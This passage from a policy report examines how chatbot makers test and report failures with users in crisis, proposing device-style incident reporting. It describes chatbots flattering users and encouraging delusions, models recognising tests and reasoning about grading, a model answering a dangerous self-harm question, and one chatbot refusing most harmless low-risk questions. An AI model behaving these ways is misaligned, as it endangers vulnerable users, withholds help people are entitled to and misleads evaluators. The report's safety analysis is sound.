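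Anthropic published mostly relative figures on delusions. The 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for encouraging users' delusions and for sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. When the models had to continue older conversations that might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10%, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not limited this set to bad conversations, so some probably needed no correction. It attributed Haiku's higher rate to training that favoured pushing back, sometimes more than users liked. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 10% figure, which is unflattering.

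### What newer cards report

All these models are now several generations old. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, as with Daniel's first remark. It ran them with and without the system that combines warning signs from several chats, and reported significant gains on every set. In the tests for teenagers, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI ran the teenage tests with its protections for under-18s in place, so those scores should be closer to what a teenager would get, although the test cases were unusually difficult.

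The Astra card also has a section from OpenAI on mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad replies. These tests can reveal failures that a fixed script misses, because the simulated user reacts to the model's replies. The card for OpenAI's October update also has a section on MentalHealthBench, a test the company had released publicly two weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build the new benchmark. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), it contains 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages, covering everyday problems as well as emergencies, and 5,262 weighted criteria for grading them. This breadth is useful, but a good overall score could hide poor replies to the small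 group of users in danger, so labs should report results for emergencies separately.

Anthropic's recent results show why a card needs to cover the product as well as the model. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic reported that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. But a company that builds its own app on Claude writes its own system prompt, so its users may still get the worse responses. Anthropic publishes the Claude.ai prompt, so the company could copy the relevant part if it knew it needed to.

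Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the results of the company's standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing, as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 about ten weeks later, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The mental health section of one recent Anthropic card has parts on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on psychosis or mania.

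### Why the scores can't rank the labs

OpenAI's 91% and Anthropic's 86% don't establish which model is better, because each score depends on how hard the lab's test prompts are. Suppose Lab A's model handles 99% of easy prompts well and 80% of hard ones, while Lab B's handles 97% and 70%. Lab A's model is better on both, but if 80% of Lab A's test prompts are hard and only 20% of Lab B's are, Lab A will report 84% and Lab B 92%.

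OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also differ in what counts as a pass. A kind reply that ends the conversation might pass OpenAI's check for forbidden content but lose marks in Anthropic's multi-turn test because it doesn't ask a question.

A model's safety results can depend heavily on which test is used. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four published test sets on several OpenAI models and on Ash, a mental health chatbot sold by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. On a set of plainly dangerous requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, GPT-5 replied safely in all 2,000 runs. On prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the general-purpose comparison model gave harmful content 29% of the time, and Ash did so 0.4% of the time.

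Another set has 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5 directly answered all of the very low-risk questions, about a third of the high-risk ones and none of the very high-risk ones, which is roughly what a clinician might want. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the very low-risk questions. Yet in their summary, Stamatis and colleagues count direct answers to questions at every risk level towards their rates of "enabling or harmful content", which makes GPT-5 look far worse than Ash (54% against 11%). Ash might have scored worse than GPT-5 if the rubric had also penalised refusing harmless questions.

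Running every model through one common test removes some of these problems. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models this way, using 48,540 simulated conversations about many aspects of wellbeing. The rankings still changed depending on the benchmark, the user's assumed age and the weight given to each measure. A common test can show that one model does better at a defined task, such as responding to a plain statement of suicidal intent, but no score can support a claim as broad as "safest chatbot".

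### Whether tests resemble real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from people who had agreed to this use of their data. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations where the judge found signs that Ash's classifier had missed. A conversation needed at least one positive check out of four to be sent to them in the first batch of 10,000, and at least three in the second.

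The classifier had 80 confirmed misses. In 77 of those conversations, the model, Ash, had itself given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm but not suicide. One user had written only "SH", in the last message of the session. Another had set up a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which people who write test prompts are unlikely to think of. The classifier missed the code, but Ash recognised it.

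Slingshot's live failure rate was 3 in 20,000 conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. The paper acknowledges that both figures are minimums. The psychologists did not read any of the other 19,200 conversations. If they had read a random 3,000 of those and found no failures, they could have estimated that the 19,200 contained at most about 19 failures. Even among the flagged conversations, the classifier alone caught at most 85% of the real cases.

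The paper concludes that test sets showed far more failures than real use. That is probably true for Ash, but the tests and the audit of live conversations also differed in other ways. Ash ran without its classifier in the tests, while the live conversations had every safeguard. The tests counted direct or harmful answers, while the audit counted missing crisis resources, so it could miss a reply that gave both a helpline number and dangerous advice. The paper is also a company's study of its own product, whose users came looking for mental health support and may state their problems more openly than someone using a general-purpose chatbot to write a cover letter. The method is still better than anything a general-purpose lab seems to have published about missed cases in live use.

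Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The Stanford researchers cut the histories into stretches of up to 20 messages. They gave a model everything up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, then returned to the original transcript for the next message. This produced 589 test cases.

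Every model from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families was delusional or sycophantic less often than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but rates were still high, and newer or larger models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour, and discouraged violence less, when it received more of the earlier conversation. Safeguards evidently still weakened in long conversations, at least for delusions.

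GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, behaved much better in the replay than in the original conversations. Moore and colleagues expected some of this improvement because they had selected conversations that went badly, and a second attempt will usually go less badly. But the original chatbots may also have had system prompts and memories of earlier chats that the test lacked, so the replay could understate the harm in a finished product. The replay also can't show whether a better reply would have changed the rest of the conversation, because the user's next message always comes from the old transcript. The 589 cases come from 18 people, who are too few to represent everyone who becomes delusional.

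Almost any test differs from real use in two further ways. Outsiders usually reach a model through the developer interface, which can behave differently from the app. The research organisation Transluce has studied this problem with access from three labs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its alignment results for Astra and has found the model reasoning about how it will be graded. A model that recognises a suicidal user as invented might take more care than it would with a real one. Labs could check whether a model recognises tests by mixing test conversations with closely matched real ones and asking the model to tell them apart.

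### What a card must state for others to repeat a test

A score is useful to another researcher if she can run a similar test and expect a similar result. To make this possible, a card has to contain seven things.

| What the card should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sample prompts, easy and hard | Nobody can judge how difficult the test was |
| The full rubric and the pass mark | A tester can't tell whether a kind reply with no helpline passes |
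| How often the grader agrees with clinicians | A change in score may come from the grader |
| The number of different prompts, and of runs for each | Readers can't work out the margin of error |
| Model version, system prompt, safeguards and other settings | The tester may examine a different product |
| Languages, with a score for each | Good results in English hide bad ones elsewhere |
| Examples of failed replies | Readers can't tell a cold reply from a dangerous one |

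Much of this information already appears in published work. Stamatis and colleagues state that they ran each prompt 100 times, give the setting that controls how much replies vary, publish their graders' instructions and describe all three failures in the live audit. OpenAI gives approximate sample sizes, which readers can use to estimate the margin of error. With 1,000 conversations, a score of 91% has a margin of about two percentage points.

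Running the same prompts repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing more prompts. In one test, each model gave 3,000 replies to 30 questions about suicide. GPT-5.1 answered the six riskiest questions directly 13.7% of the time, but nearly all of those direct answers were to a single question. If a model card gave only the average, readers would infer a general weakness, when the lab mainly needed to fix how the model handled that one question.

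Grader accuracy is the item labs are most likely to leave out. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that most experts agreed with ImpactBench's automated grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed (a kappa of 0.667). Errors of that size can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader fails 5% of good replies and passes 40% of bad ones. If a lab halves its model's bad replies from 10% to 5%, the share of replies that pass rises only from 89.5% to about 92%. A grader may also score models from its own maker too highly. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health test drawn from HealthBench, addresses this by using graders from several companies.

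### Training on the test

Labs have good reasons to keep test prompts private. Published prompts will end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and models will learn the answers without getting better at helping anyone. Some prompts also ask for methods of suicide, which nobody should circulate, and others come from real users' conversations. These reasons justify publishing only a small, rewritten sample of the prompts, but they don't justify withholding the rubric, the grader's accuracy or the number of prompts.

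Suppose a lab has 1,000 crisis prompts, publishes 200 chosen at random, and reports every new model's scores on both the published and hidden prompts. If a model gets 97% on the published prompts and 88% on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the published ones, and the 88% is more reliable. If the scores match, the published sample is still a fair guide. The lab would have to replace some of the hidden prompts each year, because staff who study the model's failures on them will gradually train it to avoid those failures.

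OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one set of tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. For crises, a lab could have clinicians who took no part in training the model write some of the test prompts. An outside body could hold those prompts to keep the lab from training on them, even by accident, though they would still pass through the lab's servers whenever someone ran the test.

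Keeping test prompts hidden doesn't reveal errors in the grading guide. A model that has learned from the same guide will score well on prompts it has never seen and repeat the guide's mistakes. To catch these mistakes, some of the clinicians who grade the replies should use their own professional judgment without seeing the guide, and the card should report how often they disagree with the official score.

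## Reporting deaths, injuries and other failures

A lab writes a system card before the public has used the model, so it needs another way to report deaths and injuries. In the United States, makers of insulin pumps, pacemakers and other medical devices have had such a system since 1984. It is called *post-market surveillance*, and it requires them to collect, investigate and report harm and malfunctions after a product goes on sale. The device rules already address some of the hardest problems a lab would face, such as how to report a death whose cause nobody can prove.

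### How device makers report in the United States

Suppose an insulin pump gives a woman too much insulin overnight, she spends two days in intensive care, and her husband phones the manufacturer to complain. The main federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, then gives the company 30 calendar days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the information can come "from any source", so a newspaper article or a lawsuit would also start the 30 days. The company counts as aware once any employee knows, including whoever answered the phone.

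The company must report deaths and serious injuries. An injury is serious if it threatens the patient's life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The company must also report any malfunction that, if it happened again, would probably play a part in killing or seriously injuring someone. For example, if an engineer sees another pump of the same model release too much insulin on a test bench, the company must report it even though no patient was attached.

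The deadline shortens to five working days if the company learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, according to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*. A fault that calls for an urgent recall would qualify.

A report gives the patient's age and sex, the outcome, a description of what happened, and the device's model and serial or lot number. The company must also investigate the cause. If it hasn't finished by the deadline, it files what it knows and sends a supplement within 30 days of learning more. Hospitals must separately report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Reporting is voluntary for patients, relatives and doctors.

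The FDA removes names and publishes most reports in a database called MAUDE, which grows by more than two million reports a year. Anyone can search the database for a particular pump and read what happened to people who used it.

The company must report the injury if its pump "may have been a factor", even without proof that the pump caused it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024). Mistakes by the user count too. The company can leave an event out only if it has information that would lead a doctor, or someone else qualified to make a medical judgment, to reasonably conclude that the device wasn't involved. Filing a report is not necessarily an admission of fault. The company may still deny that its device contributed, according to FindLaw's *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute*.

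### How the European rules differ

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets shorter deadlines for most events.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 calendar days | 15 days, or 10 if the deterioration was serious and unanticipated |
| Malfunction that could have killed or seriously injured someone | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
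| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the company has to act to prevent it | 2 days |

A European manufacturer that isn't sure whether an event is reportable must still report it on time, and can file an incomplete report first.

European manufacturers must also file a *trend report* if minor incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, in a way that could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. A lab could apply this to complaints. Suppose it normally receives 40 complaints a week that its chatbot encouraged self-harm. The number will usually vary by chance between 28 and 52, so 60 in a week would justify an investigation, even if no single complaint would.

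Makers of medium- and high-risk devices also write *periodic safety update reports*, yearly for the riskier devices and at least every two years for the rest. These include what the company has learned, how many devices it sold and an estimate of how many people use them. The American database, MAUDE, lacks the last two figures. If one pump has 400 reports in MAUDE and another has 40, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users.

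### How well device reporting works

Companies and hospitals fail to report much of the harm involving medical devices. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress has since made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries, but the FDA still warns that MAUDE, its database of device reports, is incomplete and can't show how often a problem occurs.

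Many of the reports that do arrive are late or misclassified. Everhart and colleagues found in *The BMJ* in 2025 that manufacturers had filed about 71% of their reports on time between late 2019 and 2022. The rest were late or lacked a usable date. Lalani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 23% of the reports in which a patient had died were not in the "death" category, so a search for deaths alone would have missed them.

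The FDA also kept millions of reports out of public view. For about two decades it let some manufacturers file summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and it left those summaries out of MAUDE, its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that MAUDE had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden database had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of more than five million incidents.

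The record is worse for AI devices. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices and found only 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of those reports, and it is hard to believe that the other 800 or so had almost no problems. In a 2024 paper in the same journal, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another third contained too little information to tell.

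AI faults are hard to capture in incident reports because they often don't appear as distinct events. If a hospital buys a new scanner and its software starts to miss 5% more tumours, no single patient's case reveals the change. The same is true of a classifier that fails to recognise new slang for suicide. Incident reports therefore can't replace the random samples of unflagged conversations described earlier. They are more useful for showing, step by step, how a known failure happened, which a recall figure can't do.

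### Whether a chatbot is a medical device

The FDA doesn't currently regulate general-purpose commercial chatbots as devices, according to MedTech Dive. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that software is a device if the company intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The company's statements, the product's design or the way the company distributes it can show this intent. An app sold to treat depression is therefore a device. ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells for general use, probably isn't, even if a depressed user tells both the same things.

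Congress also exempted wellness software in 2016. The exemption, quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to treating or diagnosing a disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that gives psychiatric patients a coping technique to practise each day.

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) criticises the legal test, which depends mainly on what the company intends its product to do. The research institute argues that chatbots regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose words such as "companionship" to avoid regulation. The magazine Reason (2025) responded to proposals for regulation by arguing that mental health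 chatbots offer general coping skills, don't claim to treat any condition and shouldn't bear the cost of device rules. Data & Society is more convincing about how people use chatbots, but the current test favours Reason's conclusion for now.

Reason also argued that these chatbots don't evaluate their users. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT, whose systems assess whether a user may be suicidal. A plaintiff or regulator might cite such features, and OpenAI's work with clinicians, as evidence that the company intends ChatGPT for medical use. The FDA hasn't taken this position. If it did, it would need to avoid punishing labs for adding safeguards.

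An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health on November 6, 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available tools from the discussion, but several speakers talked about them. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, argued that the distinction between wellness tools and devices was flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, asked the committee to keep wellness products under the existing rules.

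The committee mostly considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. It wanted patients and clinicians to have a clear way to report harm from the chatbot, and trials to count the dangerous situations the chatbot missed. A company selling such a chatbot today would have to report a patient's suicide attempt within 30 days if the chatbot may have contributed. OpenAI has no such duty under device law if the same conversation happens in ChatGPT.

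The FDA followed up in August 2026 with a discussion paper, which its page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper's options for monitoring devices after sale include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of real conversations. Labs could also voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about the models that devices run on.

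Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but that guidance won't help someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot unless the FDA changes what it counts as a device.

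AI laws fill only part of the gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition centers on disasters such as a loss of control over a model, so one user's suicide would not normally qualify. The EU's AI Act comes closer by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include a death that AI indirectly led to. A code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sets a ten-day limit for reporting deaths. But those reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and aren't made public.

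### How failures come to light now

The public mostly learns about chatbot failures from families, journalists and lawsuits. Laura Reiley's family found her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT about five months after her daughter died, and Reiley made them public in *The New York Times* the following month. Adam Raine died in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI 137 days after his death.

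These routes favour certain cases, because the family has to be able to unlock a phone, think to look for chatbot conversations and be willing to go public. Immigrant parents whose son wrote to the chatbot in a language they can't read may never find out. Cases in which the user survived also get less attention, though survivors can explain how the conversation affected them.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records, but they may take years, and a settlement can end the case before the public learns much. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers without disclosing the terms.

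British coroners can also question companies about deaths. At the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, who was 14, representatives of Meta and Pinterest had to answer questions about what their services had shown her, and the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death. A coroner who thinks a company could prevent further deaths can send it a public report, and the company has 56 days to reply. An inquest is more like an incident report than a lawsuit is, because it examines one death at a time and doesn't decide who is legally liable.

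### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine filed their suit in San Francisco in August 2025, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. No court has established that their allegations are true.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems recorded their son's decline in detail. They say the systems flagged 377 messages, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with one above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The Raines also allege that a photo Adam sent in his final hours, which showed preparations for suicide, received a self-harm score of 0%.

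Adam Raine's family argues that OpenAI could have ended his conversations about self-harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the family also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on suicide in the year before Adam died.

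OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November 2025 answer, in which OpenAI called the death a tragedy and argued that Adam's full chat history supported its position. Adam had told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also repeated that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

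Both sides' numbers could be right. If ChatGPT gave a referral in reply to 100 of the flagged messages, it gave none in reply to the other 277. To see which flagged messages received a referral, readers would need a timeline that put each flag beside ChatGPT's reply, not just the totals. The timeline would also have to give the model and rule versions, because the Raines allege that a change in the rules mattered.

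Under American device rules, OpenAI would have had to report the death by September 25, 2025, even if it had learned of it only from the lawsuit. The earlier suicidal thoughts make the cause of death harder to determine, but they wouldn't have excused OpenAI from reporting, because they don't rule out that ChatGPT played a part. OpenAI's first detailed public account came 91 days after the lawsuit, in a document its lawyers wrote to defend the company.

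The case is still at an early stage. In early 2026 a judge combined it with about a dozen others and paused them all until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

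### The other lawsuits

The combined proceeding covers more than suicide. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also lists a case brought by Allan Brooks, who had a month of delusional conversations with ChatGPT that Adler analysed. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more.

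Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, and two courts are examining the same ChatGPT conversations. Her estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while his estate alleges in federal court that it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A single incident report could describe the whole sequence, including the harm to someone who wasn't a user.

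State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida filed in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. Bernard and Hendrix also count four new suits that week by private plaintiffs who allege harm from OpenAI's products. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the group that filed it.

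A claim that a product is safe is easier to judge against a record of its failures. If OpenAI had published such a record, a parent or an attorney general could have compared it with the company's safety claims much earlier.

### How a lab learns of a death

Medical device makers often learn about injuries from hospitals. AI labs have no such source, and when a user dies, the lab usually sees only that the account has become inactive. Most people who stop using a chatbot have lost interest or switched to another one, so inactivity is very weak evidence that a user has died, even after a conversation about suicide.

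A user's death also can't be enough by itself to trigger a report. At the general population's suicide rate, about 10,000 of the invented service's 100 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 190 a week. In 2025, Sam Altman made a similar estimate for ChatGPT of about 1,500 people a week. Neither figure shows how many of these people had mentioned suicide to the chatbot, or whether it helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

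A better trigger is a death or serious injury with some reason to think the chatbot was involved. That reason could be a conversation about suicide, self-harm or delusions in the preceding month, or an allegation from a relative, doctor or police officer. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 people had such a conversation, and the lab learns of one in ten of those deaths. It would have to investigate about 50 deaths a year, or one a week, which a company with 100 million users can afford.

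To hear about more cases, a lab should have a reporting page that doesn't require an account, with trained staff who answer in several languages. Emergency doctors and coroners should have a direct contact. The lab should search news and court filings every day, since both would count as notice under the device rules. Survivors often return to the chatbot and mention what they did, and a classifier can be used to find those messages. A message such as "I got out of hospital yesterday" could prompt an offer of support and an internal investigation, without anyone asking the user to fill in a form.

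Matching accounts to death records would find more deaths, but the lab would have to give another organisation the names of people who had discussed suicide. A research study with independent ethical approval might justify that, but routine monitoring probably wouldn't.

### Searching the records

When a lab learns of a death, it should first stop automatic deletion of that person's data. OpenAI generally removes a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, so a week's delay can destroy evidence. If a family discovers the chatbot's involvement after five months, the conversations the user deleted may already be gone.

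The lab then has to find the right account. A relative may know an email address or phone number, but some people have several accounts or use the chatbot without logging in. Staff should confirm the death and the caller's identity before they search. Otherwise an abusive former partner could use a false report to make the lab investigate someone's private conversations.

For each relevant message, the lab needs to retrieve the classifier's score, the model's reply, any banner shown and any decision by a human reviewer. It also needs the model version, the system prompt and any summary carried over from earlier chats. These records may be stored in different systems and deleted on different dates. A lab that has the conversation but not the classifier's scores can't determine whether the system missed the crisis or detected it and did too little.

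Replaying a conversation can show whether a bad reply was a fluke. Suppose ChatGPT answered a dangerous question that it should have refused. Staff could restore the original settings and run the same conversation 100 times. If the model gives the dangerous answer 14 times, the fault is common enough to reproduce and fix. If it never does, the fault could still occur in up to about 3% of cases, which is far too often for a service this large. A lab can only run this test if it keeps its old models working. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but it can still investigate the case this way if it has kept a copy that runs.

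The last step is to search other people's conversations for the same fault. An AI judge can look for similar replies in a recent week of conversations, and clinicians can check a sample of what it finds. The results would show whether a fix would help a few people or thousands, and whether anyone else is in immediate danger.

### An incident report for chatbots

An *incident report* is a structured account of one case in which the service failed or a user came to serious harm. Suppose Daniel, the invented user from earlier, attempts suicide on the night of his two messages. He survives, and his sister tells the lab six days later.

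| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Suicide attempt needing hospital treatment; a conversation about suicide the same night |
| Deadlines | Lab learned of it on March 15, 2027; first report due March 25, full report due April 14 |
| Product and version | Consumer app, model 4.2, crisis protocol version 3 |
| 8:10 p.m. | Daniel wrote that his family would be better off without him. No flag. The model replied only about his cover letter |
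| 9:12 p.m. | He wrote that he did not want to be alive. Flagged. Banner shown; the model gave a helpline number and asked whether he was safe |
| 9:13–11:49 p.m. | 31 more messages, nine of them flagged. One more banner, at 11:20 |
| 11:50 p.m. | He asked a question with a hidden dangerous purpose. No flag. The model answered it |
| Human review | None; he had not chosen a trusted contact |
| Departures from protocol | The 11:50 answer broke the rule against giving instructions for self-harm |
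| Cause of the failure | The model gave the answer in 14 of 100 replays, but in none of 100 when the question began a new chat. The classifier scored each message alone |
| How widespread | 41 similar answers in one week of conversations |
| Correction | From April 2 the classifier also reads the previous two hours. The model gave the answer in 1 of 100 new replays |
| Link to the injury | Possible |
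| Still unknown | Whether Daniel saw the second banner |

The first report is due within ten days, the EU's limit for deaths, and can be incomplete. The full report is due within 30 days, the American limit, which gives the lab time to replay the conversation. If the fault is still putting other users in danger, the lab should fix it at once and report within two days, as European device makers must for a serious threat to public health.

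The report separates the cause of the failure from the cause of the injury. The lab can use experiments to establish what caused the failure, but it may never know what caused the injury, because Daniel had also lost his job and might have made the attempt anyway.

Labs should also report malfunctions with no known victims. Suppose the invented service's classifier stops working for six hours. It normally finds about 120,000 people in crisis a week, so it would miss about 4,300. Even if nobody ever learns what happened to them, the lab should report the outage. It should also report a software update that stops the banner from appearing in Spanish, or one that sends parents' alerts to an old email address.

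A lab should count ordinary bad replies in its live failure rate, file a trend report if they become more common, and write individual reports only for dangerous replies. If 2% of the 150,000 people in crisis each week got an ordinary bad reply, reporting each one would mean writing 3,000 reports a week, more than anyone would read.

### When nobody can prove the cause

Suicide usually has several causes, so a lab can fairly object that an incident report may attribute a death to a chatbot that played no part in it. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case shows how strong that objection can be in court, where the plaintiffs have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death.

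The device rules avoid the problem by requiring a manufacturer to report when its device *may* have contributed, and the report can include evidence that it didn't. A lab could do the same and have clinicians label the link as probable, possible, unlikely or impossible to assess, much as drug safety reviewers do. A report on Adam Raine's death would then include his earlier suicidal thoughts and the referrals as well as the flags.

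Under this low standard, a public list of deaths that a chatbot may have contributed to would certainly lead to headlines saying the chatbot caused them. The list also couldn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate, because nobody files an incident report when a person talks to a chatbot and decides to live. These are reasons to publish the number of users and an assessment of the chatbot's link to each death alongside the list, but not to wait for proof, which in most cases will never come.

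### Protecting the person in the report

Removing a name may not protect someone whose death was in the local news. Daniel's table contains enough detail for his former colleagues to recognise him, and he might be horrified to see it. The FDA has a similar problem with MAUDE, but a description of a faulty pump reveals much less about a person than their last conversations do.

A lab should write two versions of each incident report. The full version would go to a regulator or another body with authority to inspect the records. The public version would give an age range and the quarter of the year, describe the conversation without quoting it, and leave out any method of suicide, which could endanger readers. It could give the time between flags but not the time of each one. If a case is so unusual that the public version would still identify the person, the lab can withhold that report and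 combine the case with others in a yearly summary. It should publish the number of cases withheld so that the summary doesn't hide how many there were.

Survivors should be able to object to publication. If the user has died, the family's views matter, but they shouldn't always decide whether the case is published. A teenager may have told the chatbot things he was hiding from his parents, such as his sexuality or abuse at home. An investigation doesn't automatically entitle relatives to read everything he wrote.

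### The risk of being sued

Labs' lawyers will probably object most to reporting the cause of the failure. A family can often find the conversation on a phone, but it can't find out on its own that the model gave the same dangerous answer in, say, 14 of 100 replays. Reporting one death also makes a lawsuit over the next one harder to defend, because the lab can no longer say it didn't know about the fault.

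Device makers have to report, but the rule that a report isn't an admission gives them only limited protection. They may deny fault, but a plaintiff can still try to use the facts in the report against them. Congress generally barred people from using a hospital's device report as evidence in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false, but it didn't give device makers that protection.

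If a lab fixes its classifier and announces the fix, plaintiffs in California could use the announcement as evidence against it. Courts there generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but they have allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines' suit includes a strict liability claim.

Aviation has a better compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes what it believes caused them. Federal law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but the facts its investigators gather can still be used in court. A law on chatbot incidents could keep the lab's analysis of the cause out of lawsuits while leaving the timeline, scores and replies available to families. That would give labs less reason to avoid investigating.

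Until there is such a law, a lab that publishes detailed reports of deaths will take a risk that its competitors can avoid, so few labs are likely to volunteer. Labs could more plausibly start by reporting malfunctions. For example, a lab could report that its Spanish banner failed for six hours, how many people that affected and when it fixed the fault. The lab would still take some legal risk, but it wouldn't have to reveal private details about anyone or determine why a particular person died.

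## Letting outsiders check the figures

Almost every figure a lab could publish about users in crisis comes from records that only the lab can see. Partnership on AI's *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that a company's internal checks can't replace independent oversight, because without that oversight nobody knows how good the company's methods are. How much outsiders can check depends on their access. Anyone can open an account and test the product, some evaluators get help from the labs, and a few auditors may see internal records.

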